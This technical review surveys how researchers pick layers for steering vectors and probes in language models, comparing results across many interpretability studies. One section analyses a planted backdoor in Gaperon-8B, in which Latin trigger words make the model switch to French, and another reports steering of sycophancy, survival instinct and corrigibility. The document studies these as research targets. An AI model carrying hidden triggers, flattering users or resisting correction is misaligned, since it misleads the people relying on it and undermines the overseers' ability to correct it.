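Steering then raises the target's score only to the extent that the target scores high in C(d). For the continent family, the target ranked third in C(d) among about 256,000 tokens. For parity, "odd" ranked below 13,000th, which explains why steering failed even though Gemma's middle states often indicated the right answer. Across three models, the target's score in C(d) correlated with the response at .73 to .84.

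This account includes only the added vector's direct effect on the output, not the changes it causes in later layers. That approximation is fair a few layers from the end but poor in the middle of the network. The account fits one-word answers well, because the model only has to raise the score of a single token.

If the account is right, using a more sensitive instrument may not lead to a better layer, and Billa's other measurements support this. A logistic regression probe scored above 93% at every layer from 0 to 25, a curve so flat that the location of its peak means very little. Steering sequences at the probe's best layer gave a response of .004, compared with .350 at the peak of A_lin.

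Billa's explanation is that in 2,304 dimensions some boundary separates almost any two groups. This can't fully explain the result, because cross-validation tests a probe on prompts it wasn't trained on. Unequal group sizes may also have contributed. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had "November" as the answer, so if the probe's task was to pick those out, always answering "not November" would have been right 97.7% of the time.

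A more flexible probe, a small neural network, recovered 91% of the sequence answers at layer 5, long before A_lin rose above zero. Billa also tried the tuned lens, which adds a learned correction to the logit lens at each layer and detects answers earlier. Steering at the tuned lens's peak achieved 100% of the best response for places, 88% for word changes, 47% for sequences and 8% for analogies. For sums, it slightly lowered the target's probability. The tuned lens may well be better for finding when the model settles on an answer, but the logit lens's peak was the useful one for steering.

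### Behaviors without a single right word

A_lin needs a right answer that is one token long. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever they say, has no such token. For behaviors like this, researchers can measure how far apart the two groups of vectors lie along the steering direction. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) does so with the discriminability index:

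d' = |mean(P⁺) − mean(P⁻)| / √(½(var(P⁺) + var(P⁻)))

P⁺ and P⁻ are the positions of the two groups along the line through their means. If the means are 2 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d' is 4. d' is closely related to the separation that Henry tracks across layers. The paper compared whole datasets and found that those with well-separated groups were easier to steer.

In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used d' to choose which layers to steer. They studied sycophancy, hallucination, survival instinct, corrigibility (accepting correction) and myopic reward (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later) in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. For each combination of model and behavior, they steered at layers 10 to 31 with five strengths, which took 110 runs. Then they checked how much of the best layer's improvement they would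 have achieved by steering only at the layer where d' was highest. Computing d' takes almost no extra compute, because it uses the same activations as the steering vector.

On multiple-choice questions, using the layer with the highest d' gave a median of 83% of the best improvement with 5 runs. Trying the top three layers by d' and keeping the best gave 97% with 15 runs. The top-three method combines the first view and the third, since it uses d' to select candidate layers and trials to choose among them.

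The top layer was sometimes a poor choice, which the medians don't show. Steering Llama-3.1-8B towards hallucination at the top layer raised the share of matching answers from .36 to .48, while steering at the best layer raised it to .80. Overlapping groups can't explain this, because hallucination was among the behaviors with the highest d'. For sycophancy in the same model, steering at the top layer lowered the share from .86 to .82.

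*Predictable Steering*, an earlier abstract by the same group (Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues), said that d' reliably identifies the optimal layer on Gemma-2-9B-IT. In the later results for that model, the layer with the highest d' was the best one for only one of the five behaviors, although in two of the other four cases it fell short of the best layer by only one or two questions out of 50.

With free-form answers, the result depended on which activations the researchers used to build the vector. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers, and the researchers discarded strengths that produced garbled text. When they averaged activations over the whole response, the top layer achieved a median of 89% of the best improvement. With the last token before the response it achieved 80%, and with the last token of the response only 33%. The top three layers achieved 90% or more in all cases. So the peak of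 d' is a good place to start if the engineer builds the vector from whole responses or is willing to test a few layers.

Hundia and colleagues didn't compare choosing a layer by d' with choosing one at random or using a fixed layer, and their search left out layers 0 to 9, where they expected steering to work poorly. Some of the 83% may therefore reflect how many of the remaining layers steer reasonably well.

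### LayerNavigator

Steering at several layers at once can have a stronger effect, but trials quickly become impractical. A 32-layer model has 4,960 possible sets of three layers. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, score each layer separately and steer at the ones with the highest scores. The score is

S = D + C

D is discriminability and C is consistency (not the C of the output-alignment formula). Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*, spell out both terms. Each example is a pair of texts, one that shows the behavior and one that doesn't. C is the average cosine between the steering vector and each pair's own difference, so it is 1 if all pairs point the same way. D is

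D = B / (B + W)

where B is the scatter between the two groups along the steering direction and W is the scatter within them. With groups of equal size, this works out to

D = d'² / (d'² + 4)

D is therefore a strictly increasing function of d', so the two peak at the same layer if computed from the same activations. (Nguyen and colleagues first put all coordinates on a common scale, which can change the ranking.) D is .50 when d' is 2, .86 when it is 5 and .96 when it is 10. D hardly varies among well-separated layers, so C has more influence on the choice of layer.

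Sun and colleagues report better results than with existing strategies. Nguyen and colleagues compared the scores with choosing a layer at random, using six personality traits and a fixed steering strength. The figures are the average probability, in percent, of the answer that matches the trait after steering at one layer:

| Model | No steering | Random layer | Highest D | Highest D + C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
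| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 |

Choosing the layer by D alone did worse than choosing one at random on three of the five models, and on Qwen-3B it did worse than no steering. The full score did at least as well as random on all five, but its advantage ranged from almost nothing to 3.3 points. Hundia and colleagues got a much better result for separation, but they tuned the strength at every layer and left out the early layers. Either difference could explain the gap.

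Nguyen and colleagues also propose a rival score, which challenges the idea that the cleanest direction steers best. It measures how widely the pairs' differences are spread, as the length of the shortest tree of lines connecting them all. They prove that if the group means stay fixed while the scatter grows, D falls and their score rises. Across five models, with one, two or three layers steered at a time, their score did better than LayerNavigator in seven comparisons, worse in seven and the same in one. If clean separation made a layer good for steering, a score that rises with scatter should have lost most of these comparisons.

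LayerNavigator's choice can also depend on the wording of the examples. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, replaced words with synonyms or altered a few characters, keeping the meaning of each question close to the original, and then recomputed the scores. The highest-scoring layer moved by as many as 17 positions. Such a jump can happen when two distant layers have nearly equal scores, but steering at those layers may still produce very different responses. On Qwen-3B, LayerNavigator steered towards conscientiousness at layers 21 to 23 and reached 51.6%, while a variant of the rival score chose layers 33 to 35 and reached 84.9%.

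## The view that the largest increase shows where a behavior is produced

On the largest-increase view, a model produces a behavior where the level rises most, because only a change in the level is a sign that a layer contributed. Choosing the layer with the peak level can instead pick out a layer whose level is due to earlier layers. If the layer just after the peak added nothing to the residual stream, a probe would measure the same level there as at the peak. Gemma-2-2B comes close to this case when it does sums. Its level is higher at layer 24 than at layer 22, although layer 24 lowered the share of right answers by 4 points and layer 22 raised it by 28.

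The view also implies that if the model produces a behavior at one layer, intervening there should stop the behavior from forming, whereas intervening at the peak only removes it afterwards. This claim about how the model responds to intervention needs separate evidence, because the measured increase at a layer can differ from what that layer wrote, and later layers may undo a change.

### Cumulative probes and the expected layer

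*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) measured increases across the layers of BERT, an early Google language model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. The paper used eight labeling tasks, from parts of speech (is this word a noun or a verb?) to coreference (do these two phrases refer to the same thing?), to find the layer at which BERT has enough information for each.

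They argued that a probe on a single layer can't answer this, because information about a phrase may be spread over several layers and the model may discard some of it higher up. So they trained a series of cumulative probes. Probe P_l reads a weighted mix of the vectors from layer l and every layer below it, and learns the weights together with the classifier. The differential score is the gain from letting the probe see one more layer:

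Δ(l) = Score(P_l) − Score(P_(l-1))

The cumulative probe P_l has access to everything that P_(l-1) does, so Δ(l) should measure only the information that layer l adds. An ordinary increment, between probes trained on single layers, can be positive just because a layer restores information that was available earlier and then became harder to extract. A cumulative probe would already have that information from the earlier layer.

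Tenney and colleagues summarized each task by its expected layer, the average layer number weighted by the differential scores:

expected layer = Σ l · Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l)

Both sums run from layer 1 to the last layer, which leaves out the cases that the probe gets right from the words alone. The result is roughly the average layer at which the probe first labels an example correctly, so it can fall on a layer where the score doesn't change. For example, hypothetical gains of .20 at layer 1, .05 at layer 2 and .05 at layer 12 give an expected layer of 3, even though there is no gain at that layer.

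By this measure, parts of speech came first, followed by phrase structure, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. The paper's title refers to older language software, which ran the same steps in the same order.

The learned weights gave the same order of tasks but pointed to much later layers. In BERT-large, which has 24 layers, the probe with access to every layer put most of its weight on layers 9 to 20, but for many tasks the differential scores were highest in layers 1 to 7. Tenney and colleagues attribute the gap to the probe's ability to guess many easy cases from shallow statistics, while hard cases aren't resolved until much later layers. The heaviest weights tended to fall on or just after the last layers that still improved the score.

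The largest increase in an average score mostly shows where the model becomes able to solve the easy cases, which are the majority. It may resolve the harder cases far from there. In one example, a sentence says that a baseball player "smoked toronto in the playoffs". The probes first labeled Toronto as a place, and relabeled it as an organization only after identifying it as the thing that was smoked. An average over thousands of easier names would hide that late revision.

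De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, repeated the analysis on a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, each with 12 layers, and found roughly the same order of tasks. They also trained single-layer and cumulative probes at every layer. At some layers, the single-layer probe got worse while the cumulative probe got better. They suggest that the model gives up some information there to make room for new information. A researcher who applied the increase rule to single-layer probes would miss such a layer, even though it added useful information.

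Some scores from cumulative probes fell at late layers, which shouldn't happen because these probes still have access to every earlier layer. De Vries and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting, so a small gain or loss may come from the probe rather than from BERT.

They then looked more closely at parts of speech. On 85% of the test words, all 26 single-layer probes (13 for each model, counting the bare word vectors) gave the right tag. On the remaining 1,720 words, scores for closed classes, such as pronouns and determiners, rose over the first six layers and then stayed level, scores for verbs kept improving for longer than scores for nouns, and scores for adjectives and adverbs fell in the later layers. These models therefore don't produce "part of speech" in a single place, and the largest increase in the combined score may come at a layer where no single class has its largest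 increase.

### Zones of rising and falling separation

Henry made the second view into a research program in May 2026 and revised it heavily in August. Henry argues that the best layer for a probe shows only one point in a process, so researchers should follow separation, S(l), across layers and use its smoothed rise, v(l), to see where the model is building a concept. A Concept Allocation Zone is the range of layers from the low point before a peak in S to the low point after it. Henry computed these zones in 35 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The study covered seven concepts, including credibility, negation and sentiment, with 250 pairs of texts for each.

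Many of the curves had more than one peak. In Pythia-1.4B, separation for temporal order (which event came first) peaked at layer 4 and again at layer 12. Ablating the concept's direction lowered separation by 46.5% in the early zone and by 77.5% in the later one. The direction also differed between peaks, with an average cosine between a concept's early and late directions that ranged from .12 to .41 across concepts. Two peaks may therefore belong to different representations with the same label, in which case a rule that picks one layer misses one of them. For causation in GPT-2 XL, the method returned a single zone covering all 48 layers, so it did not narrow down the location.

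If late levels are inherited, damaging an early zone should lower the separation in a later one. *Geometric Evolution Maps* reports this effect in three models, where ablating a concept's shallower zones lowered separation at the end of its deepest zone in 37 of 42 cases. But in Henry's wider analysis of 28 models, a later zone depended on an earlier one in only 17.6% of the 850 testable pairs. A high level late in the network is therefore sometimes inherited from an earlier zone, but Henry's results are not evidence that it usually is.

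### Henry's prediction about where to intervene

Henry wrote down seven predictions before running the main analysis and posted them on a personal website, though not in an outside registry. One was that ablation would work best in the middle of a zone, where the model is still building the concept. Henry planned to test this by removing the concept's direction at one layer at a time and comparing how much this suppressed the concept with how much it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts.

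Henry judged this prediction "not supported". In the Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT families, the choice of layer hardly affected suppression, because the concept's direction persisted through all the layers after the zone. Ablating in late layers did the least damage to other abilities, so the best place to ablate was after the zone, not in its middle. The transmission model gives the same result if the layers after a zone write nothing and pass everything on, since erasing the state then works equally well at any of them. The choice of layer mattered more in the Qwen and Gemma families.

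Henry suggests that the first group of families encodes concepts redundantly and the second sparsely. The first group is also older, so the data can't show whether redundancy or some other difference between older and newer models is responsible. Henry also hasn't shown that researchers can use the separation curve to tell in advance which kind of model they have.

This is the most direct test so far of the idea that one should intervene where a concept is forming, and the result went against it. It doesn't quite test the increase rule, because Henry didn't separately test the layer with the largest increase. A zone includes both the rise before the peak and the fall after it, so its middle may be a different layer. A follow-up with 17 concepts rated the prediction "partially supported" because choosing the right region helped but choosing the peak layer did not, so it doesn't support the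 peak rule either.

### The layer after the zone

*Geometric Evolution Maps* proposes a different target, the first layer after a zone ends, which Henry calls the handoff layer. Henry argues that a concept's direction keeps turning inside a zone, so a direction taken at the peak might no longer match the concept's direction a few layers later. The cosine between the directions at a zone's first and last layers averaged .285. Estimation error can explain little of this turning, because when Henry split the texts in half and estimated the direction from each half at the same layer, the two estimates had an average cosine of .970 in seven models.

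The test covered 17 concepts in 29 models, or 493 cases. In each case, Henry ablated the concept once at the handoff layer of every zone and once at the peak of every zone, and measured how much separation remained at the model's last layer. Ablating at the handoff layers worked better in 341 cases.

The trouble is that a handoff layer is never earlier than the peak of its zone. Ablating later leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept before the measurement, so the handoff layers had an advantage that may have nothing to do with settled directions. Henry therefore compared them with other layers at a similar depth:

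| Handoff layers compared with | Cases | Handoff layers did better |
|---|---|---|
| The peak of each zone | 493 | 341 (69.2%) |
| One layer, matched in depth to the shallowest handoff | 382 | 361 (94.5%) |
| One layer per zone, each matched in depth | 493 | 263 (53.3%) |

The 94.5% comes from a comparison that usually set several ablated layers against a single, fairly shallow one. With equal numbers of layers at matched depths, the advantage was indistinguishable from chance (p = .456). Leaving out four models with known measurement problems raises the rate in the matched comparison to 61.2%, but only one of eight combinations of excluded models and statistical test gave a p-value below .05.

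Henry concludes that the original advantage came mostly from depth. Similarly, always steering at layer 24 in Gemma did nearly as well as the peak rule. However, the matched layers were as close in depth as possible to the handoff layers, often right next to them. Directions at neighboring layers can be very similar, so this control could easily miss a benefit that builds up gradually over a zone. It does rule out anything special about the exact layer where a zone ends.

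### How far to trust these results

Nearly all of Henry's causal evidence is about how far apart two groups of vectors are at the last layer, which doesn't directly measure what the model writes. The measure is also partly circular, as Henry points out, because the ablation removes exactly the difference between averages that separation measures. Separation is therefore bound to collapse at the ablated layer, and only the separation that remains or returns by the last layer is informative. Even that result was strange in the GPT-2 family, where ablation at the handoff layers increased the final separation for 12 of 17 concepts in the smallest model and for 10 of 17 in the next larger one.

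A pilot study tested how removing a concept's direction at one layer affects the models' next-token predictions. The effect was specific to that direction in 27 of 28 models, so the directions do matter for behavior. But removing the direction at the peak layer suppressed the concept no more than removing it at a matched control layer. The pilot didn't test the layer with the largest increase.

The August versions also withdraw much of what the May versions claimed. In May, Henry counted one of the seven predictions as supported and another as partially supported, but in August none was confirmed. The claim that concepts form in a similar order across models relied on a median rank correlation of .473, which fell to .05 in the new analysis. The correlation returns to .43 if each concept's tallest peak is used instead of the zone with the highest overall score. Henry also withdrew the claims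 that directions change abruptly between zones and that settled directions add 32.5 percentage points of suppression beyond the effect of depth.

When Henry rebuilt the dataset, the peak for credibility in GPT-2 XL moved from layer 29 to layer 45, although the model had not changed. This correction matters for any rule that infers a location from a curve.

One independent researcher did all of this work, and no other group has replicated it. A single language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, generated the texts for all seven concepts. Henry's long lists of corrections are a good sign, but the numbers could well change again. The failed prediction and the depth-matched control are probably the most credible results, because they went against the program's hypotheses.

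### Attention, probe and MLP at different depths

A curve over layers shows only the combined effect of all the components in each layer. Researchers can locate more precisely where a behavior is produced by patching the output of one component at a time. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) did this for choices between sooner and later rewards. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model with 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35. A typical prompt offered 20,000 dollars in 6 months or 500,000 dollars in 10 years, and asked which option was better over a stated period.

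They took 71 pairs of prompts with different answers and swapped the output of one component between the two runs. The attention at layers 21 and 24 and the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) at layers 31 and 35 stood out. They also swapped everything a layer adds to the stream. Restoring one layer's original addition to an altered run recovered the most at layers 21 to 24, with the highest value at layer 22. A probe trained to tell short-term from long-term options did best at layer 26.

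| Measurement | Layers |
|---|---|
| Steering has the most effect | 19–22 |
| Attention has its largest effects | 21 and 24 |
| A layer's whole addition recovers the most | 21–24 |
| The probe is most accurate | 26 |
| MLPs have their largest effects | 31 and 35 |

This is good evidence against using the peak to find where a behavior is produced. The preference was easiest to read at layer 26, but the components that mattered most were a few layers earlier and several layers later. Plausibly, attention brings the relevant information together by layer 24, and the late MLPs turn it into an answer. The probe used short prompts without amounts or dates, while the patching used the investment prompts, so the layers come from different tasks. But Rios-Sialer and colleagues also ran a gradient-based estimate, which takes less compute, on the short prompts, and it too identified layer 24 and layers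 31 to 35.

The increase rule would hardly have done better if applied to the probe. The probe's accuracy was already about 80% at layer 0 and above 95% by around layer 17. That left about four points to gain across the layers where attention had its effect, and nothing to gain after layer 26, where the late MLPs had theirs. The peak is not much sharper. If each of the 60 held-out pairs supplied two test examples, the best accuracy of 99.2% means one error in 120, so only a handful of examples separates layer 17 from layer 26. The patching results support the second view's idea of looking at what each layer adds, but not the use of increases in probe accuracy to measure it.

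Steering worked best at layer 22, where a push towards the long term multiplied the relative odds of the long-term answer by about 3.4. It worked well from layer 19 on, but its effect dropped sharply from layer 23 and was weak at layer 26. Layer 24 did worse than layers 19 and 20, though it should have done better if steering worked best where the largest contribution occurs. The earlier layers may have worked better because a push applied before the attention at layers 21 and 24 can still influence what those layers gather.

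The steering comparison is weaker evidence than the patching because it used only 20 test prompts and added vectors of the same length at every layer. Residual streams usually grow longer with depth, so a vector of that length is smaller relative to the stream at layer 26 than at layer 19. All of these results come from one small model.

### A signal that most layers only carry

The clearest example of an inherited level comes from a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes what a model does. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during training. When three particular Latin words follow an English text, the model continues in French.

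The researchers replaced the trigger with noise, restored the original vector at the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the preference for French came back. Recovery followed an S-shaped curve that rose most steeply at layers 4 and 5. Over layers 3 to 7, many attention heads copied information about the trigger into the last token's vector, and no single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect. From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stayed in place but almost no component added to it. Corrupting the last token's vector at any of these layers removed the French. The MLP at layer 31, the last layer, then turned the signal into French words and accounted for about 62% of the effect.

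More than 20 layers seem about equally responsible when compared only by how much French each layer's vector can restore. The increase rule picks out the few layers where the model assembled the signal. The rule works here partly because the curve measures an effect on the output, not just what a classifier can detect.

Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to tell ordinary French from English, and in layers 17 to 26 these classified the triggered text as English. The reading returned to nearly 100% French only at the last layer. Both the peak and the largest increase in that late rise would therefore point to layers near the end of the network. Looking there would find the MLP that produces French words but miss the heads that recognized the trigger.

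The location of the rise in the patching curve isn't fully settled. Restoring layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when random noise replaced the trigger, but 47% when common English words replaced it, so with English words almost half of the rise occurs at or before layer 3. Kulumba and colleagues say that the steepest part is at layers 4 and 5 in both cases, but with English words they tested only layers 3, 5, 7, 15 and 31, too few to confirm this. They also report a 22% effect from the attention at layer 17, the main exception to the pattern of layers that only carry the signal, but this effect varied widely between prompts and follow-up tests didn't support it.

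### From production to intervention

A large increase is better evidence of where a behavior is produced when the curve measures an effect on the output than when it measures probe accuracy. A sharp rise in an effect on the output, as in Gaperon, is fairly strong evidence that something important happens at that point. A rise in probe accuracy shows that information became easier to read, but the layer may have computed that information, copied it from another token, or made only the easy cases readable. A steep rise in probe accuracy is therefore a sensible reason to patch that layer's components first, but the patching is still needed to test whether they produce the behavior.

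Much less evidence supports intervening where the increase is largest. Henry's mid-zone prediction failed, and steering in Qwen worked as far as five layers before the layer whose attention had the largest effect. None of these studies intervened at both the layer with the largest probe increase and the layer with the highest level and then compared the model's outputs. The engineer can say that layer 22 raised the share of right answers in Gemma's sums more than any other layer did, but Billa's search over all the layers favored layer 23 for steering those answers.

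## The view that only a trial intervention shows where one will work

As the transmission model shows, two networks with identical probe curves can respond differently to the same intervention, because the effect of a change depends on how the later layers process it. This is the main argument for the third view, that the engineer can find out where an intervention will work only by intervening and looking at the output.

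Readings may still help show where an intervention will work. Training fits all the layers to one another, so later layers may tend to use information where it is easiest to read. Few researchers have checked whether they do. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, applies the increase rule to steering. In an 80-layer model, it selects the three layers where a probe's accuracy at telling anger from joy increases most. It uses three because the largest increase in noisy data could be "one lucky spike", and it describes the choice as a heuristic that still needs optimizing. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses separate procedures to choose the layer for detecting a behavior and the layers for steering it.

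### Good directions for reading and for steering

Reading and steering can favor different directions even at a single layer. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference of means, Σ describes how much examples of the same class vary in each direction, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a number the researcher chooses. When λ is large, w_λ is almost the same as Δμ. When λ is small, the formula gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot.

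Suppose, for example, that true and false statements differ on average by 10 units along one axis, with a standard deviation of 20 within each group, and by 1 unit along another axis, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A good probe relies almost entirely on the second axis, because the two groups barely overlap there. But a push along that axis reproduces only a small part of the difference between true and false statements.

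Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They adjusted the steering strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering directions were closer to Δμ than the best probing directions were. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of Δμ. For sentiment, it steered about as well as Δμ, so how much steering effect is lost by reusing a probe direction depends on the concept.

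A component's apparent share of the computation can also be a poor guide to its effect. Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable*, studied a small model that gives each component a learned, weighted mix of earlier outputs, rather than the unweighted sum used in a standard transformer, so researchers can read the weights directly. In its multilayer perceptrons, the current state had 60% of the weight and the token embeddings had 23%. Removing the embeddings lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 6.4, while removing the current state lowered it by only 1.3. Removing another source, which had about 9% of the weight, had no detectable effect. These results come from one model on an artificial lookup task. Javadov also scaled up the remaining weights after each removal, so other sources may have compensated for the missing one.

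### Emotions in three multimodal models

Wang and colleagues tested the peak rule in three models that accept text, audio and images. They trained probes at every layer to recognize five emotions. Then they steered the models towards an emotion at one layer at a time, with a push equal to a fixed share of the vector's length. They used a separate classifier to score the emotion in the text the models wrote. Relative depth runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last.

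| Model | Best layer for the probe (relative depth) | Best layer for steering (relative depth) | Distance in layers | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 27 (1.00) | 20 (.74) | 7 | .45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 25 (.81) | 15 (.48) | 10 | .55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 10 (.29) | 19 (.54) | 9 | .36 |

Before extending the test to all three models, Wang and colleagues decided to count either a correlation below .30 or a distance of at least five layers as a mismatch between reading and steering. All three models met the distance criterion, and none met the correlation criterion. The probe curves therefore give some information about where steering works, but their peaks are a poor choice of layer for steering.

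For Qwen, the choice of probe may explain part of the distance. The curve that peaks at layer 27 shows how well probes trained on audio and images classify text. A probe trained on text would be a more natural choice for deciding where to steer text, and its accuracy may peak at a different layer.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that the best steering layer always falls between .48 and .74 of the depth, while the best probing layer can be almost anywhere. The evidence for a stable band is weak. If the best layers were spread at random over the depth, three of them would fall within a range this narrow about 17% of the time. MiniCPM also hardly responded to steering. Even steering at four layers at once raised its joy score by only .022 (95% interval −.064 to .122), so the location of its best layer may be mostly noise.

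The band doesn't fit other tasks either. For Billa's one-word answers in Gemma-2-2B, where the logit lens was a good guide, steering mostly worked best at around 90% of the depth. This may be because an emotional tone has to influence many words, which could require more of the later layers.

### What the "26-fold" gap compares

The headline result of the study is that steering in the middle-to-late layers of Qwen was about 26 times as effective as steering at the probe's best layer. These are the changes in the joy score on 30 prompts:

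| Layers steered | Change in joy | 95% interval | Change with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | +.549 | .393 to .693 | −.098 |
| 18 alone | +.152 | −.004 to .313 | −.067 |
| 27 alone | +.021 | −.078 to .128 | +.019 |

The ratio of 26 is .549 divided by .021. It compares steering four layers with steering one, so it mixes the effect of depth with the effect of steering more layers. Wang and colleagues argue that depth matters more, because layer 18 alone had about seven times the effect of layer 27. But in absolute terms, moving from layer 27 to layer 18 added .131, while steering three more layers added another .397, three quarters of the total gain. The ratios are also unreliable because they divide by the effect at layer 27, which is indistinguishable from zero. Steering four late layers together, such as 24 to 27, would have been a fairer test of depth.

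Their sweep over all 28 layers is better evidence. It used 100 generated texts for each combination of layer, emotion and strength. At the stronger setting, joy responded most at layer 18 (+.194), anger at layer 17 (+.079) and sadness at layer 20 (+.040). The effects were close to zero at layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 27, so layer 27 is a bad place to steer emotions in this model, even if 26 is the wrong number. Excluding the last layer fixed the peak rule for Billa's place names, but it wouldn't help here. The probe curve keeps rising to the end, so the rule would pick layer 26, where steering also does almost nothing.

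### A formula for the best steering layer

Wang and colleagues suggest that steering needs two things: the information must already be readable, and enough of the network must remain to act on it. They call the second factor downstream plasticity. Their formula for the steering effect at layer L is

steer(L) ∝ max(0, probe(L) − θ) × max(0, L_max − L − τ)

where probe(L) is the probe's accuracy, L_max is the number of the last layer, θ is the accuracy below which steering does nothing, and τ is how many layers must remain for it to do anything.

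On their account, steering works best when the information is nearly complete but the model hasn't yet selected a word. Logit lens results give this some support. In Qwen, steering worked best at around layer 19, the probe had reached 95% of its best accuracy by layer 20, and the logit lens typically first placed the word for the target emotion among the 50 highest-ranked tokens at layer 23.

The formula has hardly been tested, because θ and τ were fitted separately for each model. With two adjustable numbers and one layer to predict, a good match isn't surprising. The formula correctly gave layer 20 for Qwen, but it gave layer 16 instead of 15 for Phi-4 and layer 10 instead of 19 for MiniCPM. The Phi-4 fit also required a τ of 14, which implies that steering has no effect from layer 17 onwards.

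In MiniCPM, steering worked best after the probe's peak, which the formula can't predict for any choice of θ and τ. After the peak, the first factor can't exceed its value at the peak, and the second factor only gets smaller. Wang and colleagues suggest that the formula is missing a third, model-specific factor.

The second factor also counts every remaining layer as helpful, although a later layer can erase a change as well as act on it. Measuring how much of a change gets through the later layers would be better than counting them, but that requires intervening, which is already the third view's approach.

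### When the peak is a plateau

Sadeghi and Becker also repeated their measurements at ten depths, with these results for Llama-3.1-8B. The probe columns give the AUROC, the chance that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it. The steering columns give the effect of Δμ, which is measured in different units for the two concepts.

| Layer | Truthfulness: probe | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering |
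|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | .886 | −.016 | .915 | .071 |
| 8 | .931 | .309 | .957 | .228 |
| 10 | .946 | **.455** | .971 | .300 |
| 12 | .958 | .427 | .979 | .457 |
| 14 | **.960** | .333 | **.980** | .849 |
| 16 | .959 | .194 | .977 | 1.109 |
| 18 | .952 | .117 | .974 | 1.065 |
| 20 | .948 | .065 | .970 | 1.097 |
| 24 | .939 | .041 | .963 | .974 |
| 28 | .937 | .011 | .964 | **1.135** |

The probe curves for truthfulness and sentiment have almost the same shape, both peaking at layer 14 and rising most between layers 4 and 8. But intervening on truthfulness works best at layer 10 and hardly at all by layer 28, while intervening on sentiment works well from layer 16 on and best at layer 28. Neither the peak rule nor the increase rule can account for this difference, because each selects the same place for both concepts.

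In all three models, the probe scores varied by at most .04 from three eighths of the depth upwards. The 95% interval at the best layer always overlapped the one at the layer Sadeghi and Becker had chosen in advance, at about .44 of the depth. With curves this flat, a slightly different test set could move the peak by several layers.

The peak rule still gave respectable results, but on average it did no better than a sensible default depth. Steering at the depth with the highest probe score would have achieved 68% to 94% of the best effect among the ten depths, averaging 77% over the six combinations of model and concept. Always steering at 0.44 of the model's depth would have averaged 78%.

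The push differed in strength between layers, which affects these comparisons. For truthfulness in Llama, it disturbed unrelated text about 15 times as much at layer 28 as at layer 4. Pushing at late layers still had little effect on truthfulness, which makes the decline with depth more convincing. If the disturbance also grew with depth for sentiment, it could explain part of the strong response at late layers.

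### Speech recognition

Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, looked for a relationship between reading and steering in speech recognition. Speech models make more errors for some groups of speakers, such as native Spanish speakers, than for others, such as native English speakers. The researchers took recordings from a group with more errors and pushed the model's vectors towards those of a group with fewer. They used three models with 24 layers each and measured the share of words the models got wrong.

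For steering Whisper from one sex towards the other, the correlation across layers between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering was .004. The probe was most accurate at layer 9 and steering worked best at layer 23, so the peak rule was off by 14 layers. For steering HuBERT by age, the correlation was .643, and the rule was off by one layer, with the probe best at layer 13 and steering at layer 12. Sex was much easier to read from the vectors than age, so high probe accuracy did not guarantee that the rule would work.

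The benefits of steering were tiny, which limits what the correlations can show. In the 22 settings that Bourrel and colleagues retested after their first search, steering never reduced word errors by as much as 0.7 percentage points. With effects this small, noise could scramble the ranking of layers and push a correlation towards zero. Noise is a less likely explanation for the correlation of .643.

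They also checked whether the effect of each intervention lasted into later layers. In Wav2Vec2, steering from male towards female raised the share of recordings that the next layer's probe classified as female from 8% to almost 100%. By the last layer, the share was about 40% with or without steering, and word errors had risen slightly. In Whisper, the share at the encoder's last layer was 97% with similar steering and 5% without, but word errors fell by only 0.24 percentage points.

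The Whisper result suggests that an intervention can also fail when its change reaches the end of the network, if the outcome hardly depends on what was changed. Speaker sex is only indirectly related to transcription errors, so steering it to reduce those errors is harder than steering a model towards joy and measuring joy. Anyone who steers one property to improve another faces the same problem.

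### Changes that fade

*Stories in Space* includes a case of lost transmission. Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rated how happy, sad or frightening they were. Steering it with a probe's weights at a single layer, near where the probes were most accurate, didn't change the ratings because the effect faded within a few layers. When the researchers steered at every layer from 7 to 14, the effect lasted to the output.

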